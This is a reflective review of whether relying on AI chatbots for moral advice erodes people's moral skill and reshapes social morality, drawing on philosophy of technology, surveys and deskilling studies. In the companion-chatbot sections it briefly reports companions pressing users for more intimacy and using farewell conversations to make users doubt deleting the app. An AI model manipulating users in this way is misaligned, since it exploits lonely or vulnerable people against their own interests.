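# Dependence on AI and the Reshaping of Human Moral Life: Is It a Distinct Catastrophic or Societal Risk?

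## The worry and the argument behind it

People increasingly ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT what they should do, as well as how to do it. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that if enough people do this for work, learning and private decisions, it could slowly change what humans value and how they tell right from wrong. Better-known fears about AI involve a system escaping human control or a criminal using one to build a weapon, but this change would not require a malfunction or any intent to harm. Writers disagree about whether it is happening, and those who think it is disagree about how bad it would be.

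Suppose a woman sorting out her family's papers finds that her brother has kept collecting their dead father's pension. She could report him, confront him or say nothing. She describes the situation to a chatbot and asks what to do. It recommends giving him a month to pay the money back and reporting him if he refuses. The advice sounds sensible, and she follows it. Some weeks later, a colleague asks her to keep quiet about a botched safety check, and she opens the chatbot again before thinking much about it herself.

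If she goes on like this, her moral life might change. That includes what she values (loyalty to family, honesty), what she notices as morally relevant (that the pension is other people's money), how she reasons about it, how she acts, and how she and others hold one another responsible. The change in responsibility is easy to overlook. If her brother demands to know why she turned him in, "the chatbot advised it" is a strange answer, and it is not obvious who owes him a better explanation.

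On both occasions she relied on AI. Reliance, a neutral term, means using an AI system's output in place of one's own work or judgement on a given occasion. If she had asked only about the penalties for pension fraud and then made up her own mind, she would have relied on the chatbot for the law but not for the decision. Researchers often study a narrower fault, overreliance. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) define it as relying on language models (the systems behind chatbots) beyond their warranted capabilities, for instance by accepting a wrong answer. They point out that overreliance is harder to detect in life choices and ethical judgements than in medicine or programming, because there is no clear benchmark for a correct answer. But the worry about moral life applies even when the advice is good. The advice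 about the brother may have been excellent, and she would still have acted on it without weighing the decision herself.

Dependence is a lasting pattern of reliance that a person or institution could not easily give up. Ibrahim and colleagues draw a similar distinction between failures on single occasions and a pattern of substituting algorithms for personal judgement, noting that either can arise without the other. Asking about two dilemmas does not make the woman dependent, but she would be if, some years later, she could not make this kind of choice when the service was down. An institution can become dependent faster. A company that has dismissed the staff who used to read job applications cannot easily go back to reading them.

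Social morality is the moral beliefs and habits that people in a population actually have, as opposed to what is truly right or good. For example, some families regard reporting a brother as a betrayal, and others regard it as a duty. If enough people took the same advice and moved from the first view to the second, social morality would have changed, whether or not the new view was better. So evidence that chatbots change people's moral beliefs does not by itself show that anyone has lost anything.

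### Eisikovits and his forerunners

This worry is older than chatbots. E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) depicts people who live alone in underground rooms, depend on a machine for everything and have lost the ability to manage without it. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people should not hand certain decisions, such as a judge's, to computers, even if computers could make them.

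Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, gave a short modern statement of the worry in a 2023 essay for The Conversation, which Scientific American reprinted as *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*. In May of that year, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that set the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Eisikovits thought the comparison was a poor one. COVID-19 had killed almost 7 million people, and the bombs at Hiroshima and Nagasaki probably more than 200,000. He argued that AI was nowhere near able to do such damage because it executed specific tasks, could not plan the chain of subordinate goals that the disaster scenarios require, and had no autonomous access to enough critical infrastructure. He called the catastrophic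 fears "overblown and misdirected" and thought they obscured a subtler harm.

That harm is "existential in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense", by which he means that AI can degrade abilities and experiences that people consider essential to being human. His main example is judgement. People constantly decide whom to hire, who should get a loan and what to watch. As algorithms take over more of these decisions, people get less practice and are likely to become worse at making them. He also thinks people will lose chance encounters as recommendation engines replace accident with prediction. People value stumbling on a place or a person and later appreciating the part that accident played. Critical thinking suffers too, he argues, because ChatGPT is doing away with the writing assignment, a key tool for teaching it. He concludes that the species will survive but its way of existing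 will be poorer.

Only some of these losses are moral in the narrow sense. Hiring and lending raise questions of fairness, while choosing a film rarely does. Chance encounters matter here only because moral life includes what people value. Eisikovits also offers no measurements, so his claim that judgement fades with disuse remains a plausible generalisation.

His case against the extinction fears has held up less well than the rest of his argument. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that by December 2026 OpenAI was selling personal agents called dots that act without a prompt, browse websites on their own remote computers, sign in to accounts with the user's permission and pay for purchases once the user confirms. These agents are far from cataclysmic, but they do more than execute specific tasks. The erosion he describes does not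 depend on this point. Someone can fear both a slow loss of judgement and a loss of control over AI, and more capable agents probably let people hand over more decisions.

*AI's Catastrophic Risk Isn't Rogue Machines, It's Cognitive Surrender* (Liu, 2026), a student essay, restates the worry and adds a cause that Eisikovits leaves out. It uses the phrase "cognitive surrender" for the habit of adopting AI output without checking it. Eisikovits argues that people lose judgement because they stop practising it. Liu thinks they also lose the motive to acquire skill in the first place, because people study for years in the expectation that competence will be rewarded, and a free tool that already does the work better weakens that expectation. Liu's evidence on this point is mostly personal testimony about classmates who finish projects with a few prompts and about a feeling of emptiness when coding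 with AI. The two writers describe overlapping losses, but Liu calls the result a catastrophic risk in the essay's title, while Eisikovits insists that the world will not end.

### How many people ask AI what to do

ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and more than 100 million people pay for it, according to figures Mediasat reported after an OpenAI briefing on 2 December 2026. OpenAI had already cited 1.2 billion by late September, up from 1 billion in August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, so either growth slowed in the autumn or the company had not updated the figure. The counts are OpenAI's own and cover every use of ChatGPT, most of which has little to do with right and wrong.

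For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February on behalf of the Pew Research Center. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. Around four in ten adults used them to search for information, one of the most common purposes, and one in ten used them for emotional support. Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support, according to the age breakdown accompanying Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. Roughly seven in ten non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

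*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a May survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, included direct questions about advice. It found that 27% of American adult internet users had turned to AI in the past six months for some social or personal purpose, which could include amusing themselves. Of this group, 38% had asked for advice on personal matters such as relationships, friendships or life choices, or about one in ten adult internet users. On a looser question, 53% of the group agreed that they turn to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with other people, or about one in seven adult internet users. In the same group, 31% had used a chatbot to explore how to deal with major family issues, 26% to explore their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs, and 11% to explore whom or what to vote for.

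In the same survey, 24% of the group said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 40% said they would miss it a bit, and 36% said not at all. People can miss something a lot even if they can do without it, so presumably only some of that 24% are dependent.

The British figure is higher than the American one in ten. The polling firm Ipsos interviewed a representative sample of 2,189 people aged 16 to 75 and found that nearly one in five turn to AI for personal advice. The share is much larger among people who use chatbots heavily. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of reliance on AI advisers, found that 45% of its 121 participants asked a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week and only 12% never did. But these participants don't represent the public, because 43% of them used chatbots several times a day,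 compared with roughly one in six US adults in the Pew survey.

Personal advice is an imperfect proxy for moral advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on a random sample of 1 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026. After filtering for unique users, about 6% of the remaining conversations, some 38,000, were requests for personal guidance, in which users asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Ethics was one of five categories that shared the remaining quarter, but this probably understates the moral content, because Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic. The woman with the pension problem would most likely have been filed under relationships or legal matters. Claude itself did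 the sorting, and its users are not representative of other people.

People also don't always follow the advice they ask for. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with a representative British sample of 2,302 people. Of the participants who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. Some may have been inclined to do the same thing anyway, in which case the model confirmed their judgement rather than replacing it.

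The most extreme cases are conversations that *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world use, classifies as moral arbitration. Users repeatedly asked "is this okay" or "am I doing the right thing" about spending, dating, substance use and careers. The AI told them what they "should" and "must" do, and they often adopted its standards. Some of these exchanges ran past 200 turns. Descriptions like these show that the behaviour exists, but not how common it is.

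### Six premises

Put as an argument, the worry runs as follows.

1. Many people rely on AI for choices with moral content.
2. This reliance weakens their moral skill (the practised ability to notice what matters in a situation, weigh it and act well) or changes their moral beliefs.
3. These changes spread through the population and are hard to reverse.
4. They are a loss, and not just a difference.
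5. The loss is large enough to rank with catastrophic or major societal risks.
6. Other AI risks do not already cover it.

If all six are true, dependence on AI endangers moral life in a way that should be treated as a separate risk of AI. Eisikovits commits himself to something like (1), (2) and (4). He says little about whether the erosion could be undone, and he would reject the strongest reading of (5).

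Premises (1) to (3) are empirical, so surveys, experiments and usage records bear on them. But (3) is partly a forecast, which present data can support only indirectly. The "or" in (2) joins two different effects, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The woman might become worse at seeing what is at stake in a family fraud, or she might see it as clearly as before but come to think that loyalty to a brother counts for less.

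Premise (4) is a value judgment that no survey can settle, because calling a change a loss requires some standard of what was worth keeping. Premise (5) combines a factual question about how many people lose how much, and for how long, with a value judgment about how that loss compares with deaths or economic damage. Premise (6) depends partly on causes and partly on where one draws the boundaries between risks.

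The argument can support the conclusion that dependence on AI is a societal risk, or the stronger conclusion that it is a catastrophic one. A societal risk is a risk of harm to institutions, relationships or shared culture, and it need not involve a single disaster. To establish one, a defender needs only a modest form of (3); a loss that reached many people and took a generation of effort to repair would be enough. The threshold in (5) is much higher for a catastrophe, which laws and company policies usually define by deaths or damage. Without a death toll, a defender would probably have to show that the change was both very widespread and close to permanent.

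Invented numbers can illustrate how much this matters. Suppose a reader gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold. The chance that all six hold is then about 26%. If the reader asks only whether the risk is societal, not whether it is catastrophic, and so raises (3) and (5) to 95%, the chance becomes about 37%. If the reader also doesn't need the risk to be distinct, they can drop (6), which raises the chance to about 46%.

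## How technologies change what people hold right and good

Premise (2) is that reliance on AI weakens people's moral skill or changes their moral beliefs. A change in moral beliefs would not be new. Philosophers speak of techno-moral change when a technology helps change social morality, and they have studied many cases from before AI. The contraceptive pill, for example, helped change what people thought of sex outside marriage.

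John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra, who write on the ethics of technology, describe six ways that technologies change what people hold right and good. A technology can change the options people have, or how hard those options are to choose. It can make new relationships possible, change what people in a relationship expect of each other, or shift power between them. It can also change how people perceive a situation, by giving them new information or new ways of picturing it. In *Technical Morality with John Danaher*, an interview recorded in 2024 for the podcast Pondering AI, Danaher calls the first two the most important because the changes in relationships largely follow from them.

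Danaher and Sætra's taxonomy is meant only to explain how moral beliefs and habits change. They would describe the spread of a cruel custom and the end of one in the same terms. Premise (4) addresses whether a change is a loss.

### New options and lower costs

In the early 1950s hospitals began to use mechanical ventilators, which pump air into a patient's lungs and can keep the heart beating after the brain has stopped working. Such patients had previously died soon, so nobody had to decide what to do with them. Now doctors could continue ventilation or stop it, and as transplant surgery developed they could also keep a body going to preserve its organs. In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel describe the confusion that followed. In 1955 a neurologist said of comatose patients that doctors had "no language to describe them". In 1957 anaesthesiologists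 asked Pope Pius XII for guidance, and he replied that defining death was a matter for doctors. Two American newspapers drew opposite conclusions from his answer.

In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School published criteria for what became known as brain death. Surgeons could then remove organs from patients whom doctors would once have considered alive, while still following the rule that a donor must be dead. By 1980 an American law commission had proposed a matching legal definition, and all 50 states soon treated brain death as death. According to a critical essay on Project Syndicate, this happened with very little public discussion. Some families never accepted the new definition. Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018) describes the case of Jahi McMath, a California girl who grew and went through puberty during the nearly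 five years her family contested her brain death.

Danaher uses the student essay as an example of AI creating a new option. Students can now have a chatbot write part or all of an essay, and people disagree about whether schools should allow it. Both the practice and the disagreement are documented. But schools have not yet agreed on anything like the 1968 criteria, so it is too early to say how the new option will affect people's idea of honest work.

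The pill, which American regulators first approved in 1960, is the standard example of a technology that changes moral views by making an existing option less risky. People could already have sex outside marriage, but on one estimate a couple using no contraception had about an 85% chance of pregnancy in a year, and effective contraception cut this to less than 5%. That removed one reason for the taboo. Other reasons remained, and people did not change their minds all at once. Nickel and colleagues describe students and staff at a Californian university who were unsure whether the campus health service should supply contraceptives. Many Catholics softened their views in the 1960s while the Church's leaders held firm. Some Black women distrusted birth control programmes because of a history of white control over Black sexuality, but also had to resist Black nationalist leaders who wanted them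 to have more children.

AI has made it easier to find the right words. A man who would once have spent an evening on a letter to his widowed aunt can now produce a decent one in a minute. The moral effect of this change is conjecture. People might come to think less of a well-phrased letter because it no longer proves that anyone took trouble over it. They might also prize a clumsy handwritten one more than before.

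### What people owe one another

Transport and telecommunications let people form relationships with many more people. A gay teenager in a conservative village could move to a city or find friends online. These relationships raised new moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to stop replying, without explanation, to someone known only online.

With AI, the new partner can be the machine itself. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) cites a survey of 2,431 American adults aged 18 to 30, in which about one in seven of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly talked to a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. These relationships are documented, but whether people will come to think they owe such a partner anything is conjecture. Even Danaher and Sætra, who wrote the taxonomy, disagree about what the relationships are worth. Danaher has argued that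 friendship with a robot could have the kind of value that human friendship has, while Sætra thinks love for a robot is deficient because it rests on convenience and control. In the Pondering AI interview, Danaher adds that nobody is sure whether to class chatbots as tools, colleagues or friends, and that some companies may benefit from the uncertainty.

Technology also changes what people expect within relationships they already have. When telephones were attached to walls, anyone who left the house had an excuse for not answering. People with mobile phones no longer have that excuse, and may have to explain why they ignored a call. Email had a similar effect in offices, and some countries have responded by restricting employers from sending messages out of hours. The duty to be reachable arose without anyone intending it, because once people could answer, others began to blame them when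 they didn't.

A duty to disclose the use of AI may be forming in the same way, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Many academic journals now require authors to declare whether they used AI. Danaher says many researchers are evidently not honest about this, since published papers contain stray phrases that only a chatbot would write. He adds that many professors believe their students have a duty to be open about using AI but are unsure whether they share it.

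The home pregnancy test shows how a device can shift power. Before it arrived in the late 1970s, a woman who wanted medical confirmation of a pregnancy had to go to a doctor. With the test she could find out alone, and most of the women whose accounts Nickel and colleagues consulted had decided what to do before they told anyone. Some in the medical profession resisted, and a 1976 letter to a public health journal called for legislation to limit the use of "such potentially dangerous kits". Early users faced gossip, and many travelled to another town to buy a test. Over time, people came to see a woman who used one as taking charge of her own body.

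AI companions can shift power the other way, towards a company. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) draws on interviews, a survey and Reddit posts by people who had formed relationships with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. When the company updated the model or tightened its safety rules, some companions changed character or turned cold, and their users described distress and grief. Some copied their chat records and instructions to a rival company's model in the hope of getting the same companion back. These accounts document the users' dependence on the company's decisions. The users also complained that the company had not been open with them about the changes, which suggests they think it owes them something, though it is not yet clear whether others will agree.

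### What people see

The best-known case of a technology changing perception is obstetric ultrasound, as described by the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek (2008) in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*. Verbeek points out that the scan shapes how parents see the fetus. At 11 weeks a fetus is about 8.5 centimetres long and weighs 30 grams, yet on the screen it can look as big as a newborn. It appears to float in empty space, apart from its mother's body, so parents see a separate person. They also see a possible patient, because the scan measures the fold at the back of the neck to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome. Once the scan is available, parents have to decide whether to have it, and others may call it irresponsible to decline.

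Verbeek calls this mediation. He thinks a technology helps shape both the situation people face and their role in it, so a moral decision belongs to the person and the device together. In *Technology design as experimental ethics* (2013), he extends the point to mobile phones, which he thinks help shape how people are "real" for each other. One objection is that this view makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. The philosopher Aaron Smith, whom Verbeek quotes, holds that in complicated situations the human who set things in motion may be difficult to find but "is always there". Verbeek replies that clinging to Smith's picture understates what technologies do.

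The worry about AI does not depend on Verbeek's strong claim. In the pension case, the chatbot's advice to give the brother a month to repay presents the problem as a debt with a deadline. The woman might otherwise have thought about why he was short of money or what their father would have wanted. She could still be fully responsible for what she did next, even if the chatbot had influenced which considerations occurred to her.

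Sætra's own example of how AI might change perception is more speculative. He calls it "robotomorphy", a tendency to think of people as if they were robots. Someone who works with machines all day might begin to see a colleague's hesitation as a malfunction, and so be more willing to let software steer people towards the efficient choice. This conjecture is plausible because people have often modelled the world on their tools, as early physicists did when they pictured the universe as a clock.

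### A companion that is always patient

Most technologies work through several of these mechanisms at once. Suppose a man whose marriage has just ended starts talking to a companion chatbot at two in the morning. The chatbot gives him a new option, since nobody he knows is awake. Talking to it is also easy, because he needn't feel embarrassed or listen to anyone else's troubles in return. After some months he thinks of the chatbot as a sort of friend. Then he phones an old friend, who listens for half an hour and says she has to get up for work. A year earlier he would have been grateful for the half hour, but now he may think her cold.

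The last step is the one that matters for social morality, and it is mostly conjecture. The host of the Pondering AI interview wonders whether people who are used to AI will show less grace towards fallible humans. *Large Language Lovers* suggests that AI companions could change how available people expect one another to be, much as email changed how quickly colleagues expect a reply. Neither source includes measurements of these effects.

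Chen and Hiniker come closest to one. They interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, and 12 of them also completed a diary exercise about key moments in the relationship. Participants said that the relationship had raised their expectations of future human partners. Some welcomed this because it gave them the confidence to wait for someone who would treat them well. But participants also described expectations that no person could meet, less interest in human romance, and an attachment that felt like a drug. The researchers recruited largely through online communities for users of AI companions and had no comparison group. They asked what people expected of romantic partners, and didn't examine friendships or how participants treated other people. The study makes the man's reaction believable but doesn't show that it is common.

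The old friend wouldn't necessarily end up with heavier duties, either. The mobile phone took away an excuse for not answering, but friends might find a new one in AI companions. If everyone has a companion to talk to at two in the morning, friends may feel less obliged to pick up, and calling at that hour may seem inconsiderate. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, found that a companion could supplement their human relationships, or could replace offline conversation when it was easier to reach than other people.

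Companions can also change users' moral views through power and perception. Users in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reported that their companions pushed for more intimacy, and one said that a farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything" about deleting the app. They also said that their companions always seemed to share their perspective and see the best in them. If the divorced man comes to think that this is how being understood feels, a friend who tells him he treated his wife badly may seem disloyal. But some users in *Large Language Lovers* found a companion more authentic when it disagreed with them, so not everyone wants constant agreement.

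One man's disappointment would change social morality only if many other people also adjusted what they expect, including people who have never used an AI companion. Technologies do sometimes have effects this broad. The economist Marina Adshade argues that the contraceptive pill weakened the stigma of having a child outside marriage, although its purpose was to prevent births. Once sex outside marriage was more acceptable, more people had it, some of them without contraception or with contraception that failed. Births outside marriage became more common, and people minded them less. This would have been hard to predict from the pill alone. One technology can also remove an option that another created, as when a lock that tests a driver's breath prevents the drunk driving that cars made possible.

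### The part that concepts play

The six mechanisms leave out changes to the concepts that moral rules depend on. The ventilator gave doctors a new option, and the rule that organs may come only from the dead survived, but the concept of death changed, and with it the patients to whom the rule applied. *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance* (Halsband, 2025) explains why the old concept stopped working. A patient on a ventilator with no brain stem activity counted as dead by the test of brain activity and unaided breathing, but as alive by the test of heartbeat, so a doctor could know every medical fact about the patient and still not know which moral rules applied.

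Philosophers have begun to call such cases conceptual disruption. Marchiori and Scharp (2024), in *What is conceptual disruption?*, define it as an interruption in how concepts normally function, and they reject accounts that reduce it to uncertainty about when a concept applies. Hillenbrink and Löhr (2026), in *Do New Technologies Change Our Moral Norms?*, see similar strain on the concepts of responsibility and health from technologies such as autonomous weapons and gene editing. *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* notes that contact between cultures can also cause disruption, and recommends conceptual engineering, which means deliberately revising or designing concepts.

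The same device can lead to different moral results partly because people classify it differently. If the divorced man thinks of his companion as a friend, its patience becomes a standard that his other friends can fail to meet. If he thinks of it as more like a diary, he has no reason to hold them to that standard. Similarly, if the woman with the pension problem considers the chatbot an adviser, she may feel that it shares responsibility for reporting her brother. She would see the decision as hers alone if she considered the chatbot closer to a reference book.

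But the people who settle the concept have interests. *A change of heart and a change of mind?* (1997), a historical study based on the Harvard committee's files, disputes the idea that life support created brain-dead bodies and that brain-wave recording dictated how to define them. The ventilator made the question urgent, but medical researchers argued over the details throughout the 1960s, and the needs of transplantation, perhaps of kidneys more than hearts, particularly influenced the final criteria.

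Danaher and Sætra accept this, holding that technology contributes to moral change alongside religion, institutions and material conditions, and rarely settles the outcome by itself. *The Technological Mediation of Morality* (2021), an essay on Danaher's blog, places some of the responsibility on people, because everyone who designs or uses a technology has some say in its moral meaning. For AI companions, that includes the companies that decide how a chatbot responds when a user tries to leave.

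### What the precedents mean for premise (2)

Given this history, it would be surprising if a technology that more than a billion people use every week did not change moral beliefs. This supports the claim about beliefs in premise (2) but gives little support to the claim about skill, because the histories of the pill and the ventilator show that people changed their minds but contain little evidence about whether anyone became worse at moral judgement.

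Since the pregnancy test and the pill also changed beliefs, anyone defending the worry about AI has to base it on the direction, speed or quality of the change AI brings. Speed is the easiest of these to overstate. More than 15 years passed between the first use of ventilators and the Harvard criteria, while ChatGPT gained its present audience in about four years. But people can adopt a product much faster than they revise their ideas of loyalty or friendship, and no one has shown that those ideas are changing at the same pace.

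Whether people openly debate a moral change may matter more. Nickel and colleagues point out that some moral changes set off open argument, while others happen calmly as people adjust to a new way of doing things. The bioethicist Robert Baker, whose work they discuss, uses the term "moral drift" for change that no reformer intended. The criteria for brain death came from a committee, and critics could read them and object. People who consult a chatbot about a brother or a friend do so individually and mostly in private. If the advice they get leans the same way, their views could shift together without any of them knowing there was something to argue about.

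## How moral skill is learned and could be lost

The claim in premise (2) that reliance on AI weakens moral skill is based more on a theory of how people acquire that skill than on history. The theory goes back to Aristotle, and if it is right, people who stop making moral decisions should get worse at making them.

### Learning by practice

Aristotle thought that people become fair or brave in roughly the way they become builders, by doing it badly at first and having someone correct them. They eventually acquire practical wisdom (*phronesis*). *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes this as the ability to handle questions that no rule settles, such as where bravery turns into recklessness. On this account, a person with good judgement rarely works through a moral problem step by step. She sees what the situation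 calls for, does it and feels good about it, and she falls back on rules only when a case puzzles even her.

Suppose a new manager has to tell a member of her team that his work isn't good enough. The first time, she is too blunt, and he stops speaking in meetings. The next time, she is so gentle that the employee thinks she has praised him. After a dozen conversations, she can tell within a minute how much someone already knows and how much he can bear to hear. She probably couldn't write down what she has learned. If a chatbot had scripted these conversations from the start, the early ones would have gone better, but she would have missed most of the practice. She would also have missed much of the feedback, because people would have been reacting to the chatbot's words.

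The philosopher Julia Annas (2023) also compares acquiring a virtue with learning a practical skill, but she adds a later stage of reflection. People first pick up their moral dispositions from their culture, including from role models, books and films. Once they are old enough to reflect, they can ask whether those dispositions aim at the good or are merely conventional. On her view, examining what they have learned through practice is part of the skill.

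### Vallor's argument

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, developed the idea of moral deskilling in a 2013 paper on the military and a broader one in 2015. Green's *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling* credits her with the idea and defines it as losing skill at moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. Vallor started from an older debate in sociology. When factories automated in the twentieth century, machinists' craft knowledge lost much of its economic value, while engineers and office workers gained new skills. She asked whether something similar could happen to moral skills.

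1. People acquire moral skills by repeated practice in particular activities, such as caring for a sick parent or commanding soldiers.
2. They need these skills to develop practical wisdom and a good character.
3. Some technologies take over these activities, or change them so that they no longer exercise the skills.
4. So unless people get the practice some other way, they will lose the skills or never develop them, and their wisdom and character will suffer.

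Vallor's examples in 2015 were automated weapons, new media and social robots. A care robot shows why step 4 includes the word "unless". A daughter who bathes her disabled father every morning gets a lot of practice in patience and tact. If a robot takes over the bathing, she may lose that practice, but she may also stop being exhausted and resentful and become better company for him. Vallor accepts that technology can produce moral upskilling as well as deskilling. She worries that market and cultural forces do not currently favour the better outcome, so her conclusion is a conditional warning rather than a forecast.

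Keeping a person in charge may not prevent the loss of moral skill. Armies often promise to keep a "human on the loop", meaning someone who supervises an autonomous weapon and can step in. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, argues that the risk of deskilling remains significant even then. One likely reason is that an officer who watches a machine pick targets, and almost never overrules it, gets little practice at deciding. The same could be true of someone who reads a chatbot's recommendation, finds it reasonable and follows it.

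In a later chapter, *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017), Vallor questions whether people will get new kinds of practice to replace the old. Historically, automation has eventually created new fields of human expertise. She thinks current technical, political and economic conditions may break this pattern, because machine expertise, or something that looks like it, will often be a cheaper substitute for human expertise.

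A gap remains between steps 3 and 4. A man who lets a chatbot handle every awkward email at work still has to deal with his children, neighbours and in-laws. AI would deprive him of practice only if it handled much more of his life than his job.

### Small decisions and attention

Eisikovits's claim that judgement fades without practice helps to fill this gap. He and Dan Feldman had already given it an Aristotelian basis in *AI and Phronesis* (2022), which focuses on routine decisions, such as whether someone is creditworthy or where to send police officers. They rely on Aristotle's point that people build virtue gradually by habitually exercising judgement. If that is how virtue grows, people who leave many small judgements to a technology could eventually lose their competence at large ones. Few people command soldiers, but almost everyone makes small judgements, so this version of the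 argument applies to far more people than Vallor's examples do.

It also assumes that people tend to get better at judging by making small judgements. A loan officer who sees hundreds of applicants a year may learn to tell a careless borrower from an unlucky one. He may also learn to distrust people from a certain part of town, and feel surer of it every year. When practice mostly entrenches a prejudice, losing that practice does little harm.

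In *Attention, Moral Skill, and Algorithmic Recommendation* (2025), Nick Schuster and Seth Lazar argue that good habits of attention are themselves moral skills, because nobody can respond well to something they have failed to notice. The recommendation algorithms on online platforms direct people's attention to what they are likely to engage with, which often differs from what matters. Schuster and Lazar think this can make good habits of attention harder to develop, and that the bad habits can persist offline. They also accept that a recommender could in principle help by filtering an overwhelming amount of information and pointing people to things that deserve attention.

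The argument depends mostly on the step from online to offline, which is also the hardest to establish. But Schuster and Lazar have identified the part of moral skill that an adviser is least able to replace, which is noticing a moral problem in the first place. The woman with the pension problem had noticed something wrong before she opened the chatbot, and she would not have asked about her brother's conduct if she had thought of it as ordinary family muddle.

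### How far moral skill resembles technical skill

Aristotle compared virtue with craft but distinguished them. A potter who makes a bad pot on purpose may still be an excellent potter, but someone who humiliates a friend on purpose is not an excellent friend. Virtue requires that a person choose the act for its own sake and from a settled character. That motive and character may not fade with disuse as a technique does. The woman who consults a chatbot about her brother might care as much as ever about doing right, and her asking is some evidence that she does. The deskilling argument is therefore stronger for noticing and weighing what matters morally than for caring about it.

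Curzer (2023) points to two more differences between learning virtue and learning a skill. Someone who takes up the violin starts almost from nothing, but people develop a mix of good and bad habits before anyone tries to train them in virtue, so training mostly means replacing bad traits with better ones. Becoming virtuous also takes more luck, such as having reasonable health and, if possible, a coach, than learning even quite complex skills. On this view, a child whose parents are cruel or absent has little good practice to lose, and a decent chatbot might be the best coach available.

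Feedback is also worse in moral life than in most crafts. The manager could see the man's face fall, but if the woman reports her brother and he never speaks to her again, she will not easily find out whether she was right. People may therefore learn little from most moral decisions, and so lose little by handing some of them to AI. But if their judgement did deteriorate, it could also take them a long time to notice.

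### Endoscopists without their AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from medicine. Endoscopists examine the colon with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of how well doctors in Poland performed without this software after their clinics began using it routinely.

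*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres. They performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, 795 in the three months before the AI software arrived and 648 in the three months after. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the fall could be small or alarming. The study had no control group, and a change in the patients or the season might explain part of the result. In comments published in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against blaming AI alone.

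A Norwegian trial with a different design did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

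| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group from the first phase to the third, and so no sign that the doctors had gained or lost skill.

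Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using AI. That would be good news for anyone who gives up AI, but most chatbot users have no plans to. The Norwegian result is also less solid than the total of 5,013 suggests. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all seven gained experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

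### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American participants. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. About half had the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given the model the solutions in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the sidebar without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for those who had worked alone. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up, because participants knew there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

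The gap in the first experiment was probably inflated, because the researchers had excluded anyone who failed to solve at least three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before the AI was available. The gap in solving rates shrank to 71% for people who had had AI against 77% for those who had not, and the gap in skipping rates, 10% against 7%, was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, which used reading comprehension, people who had had AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly, against 89% for the others, and skipped 8%, against 1%.

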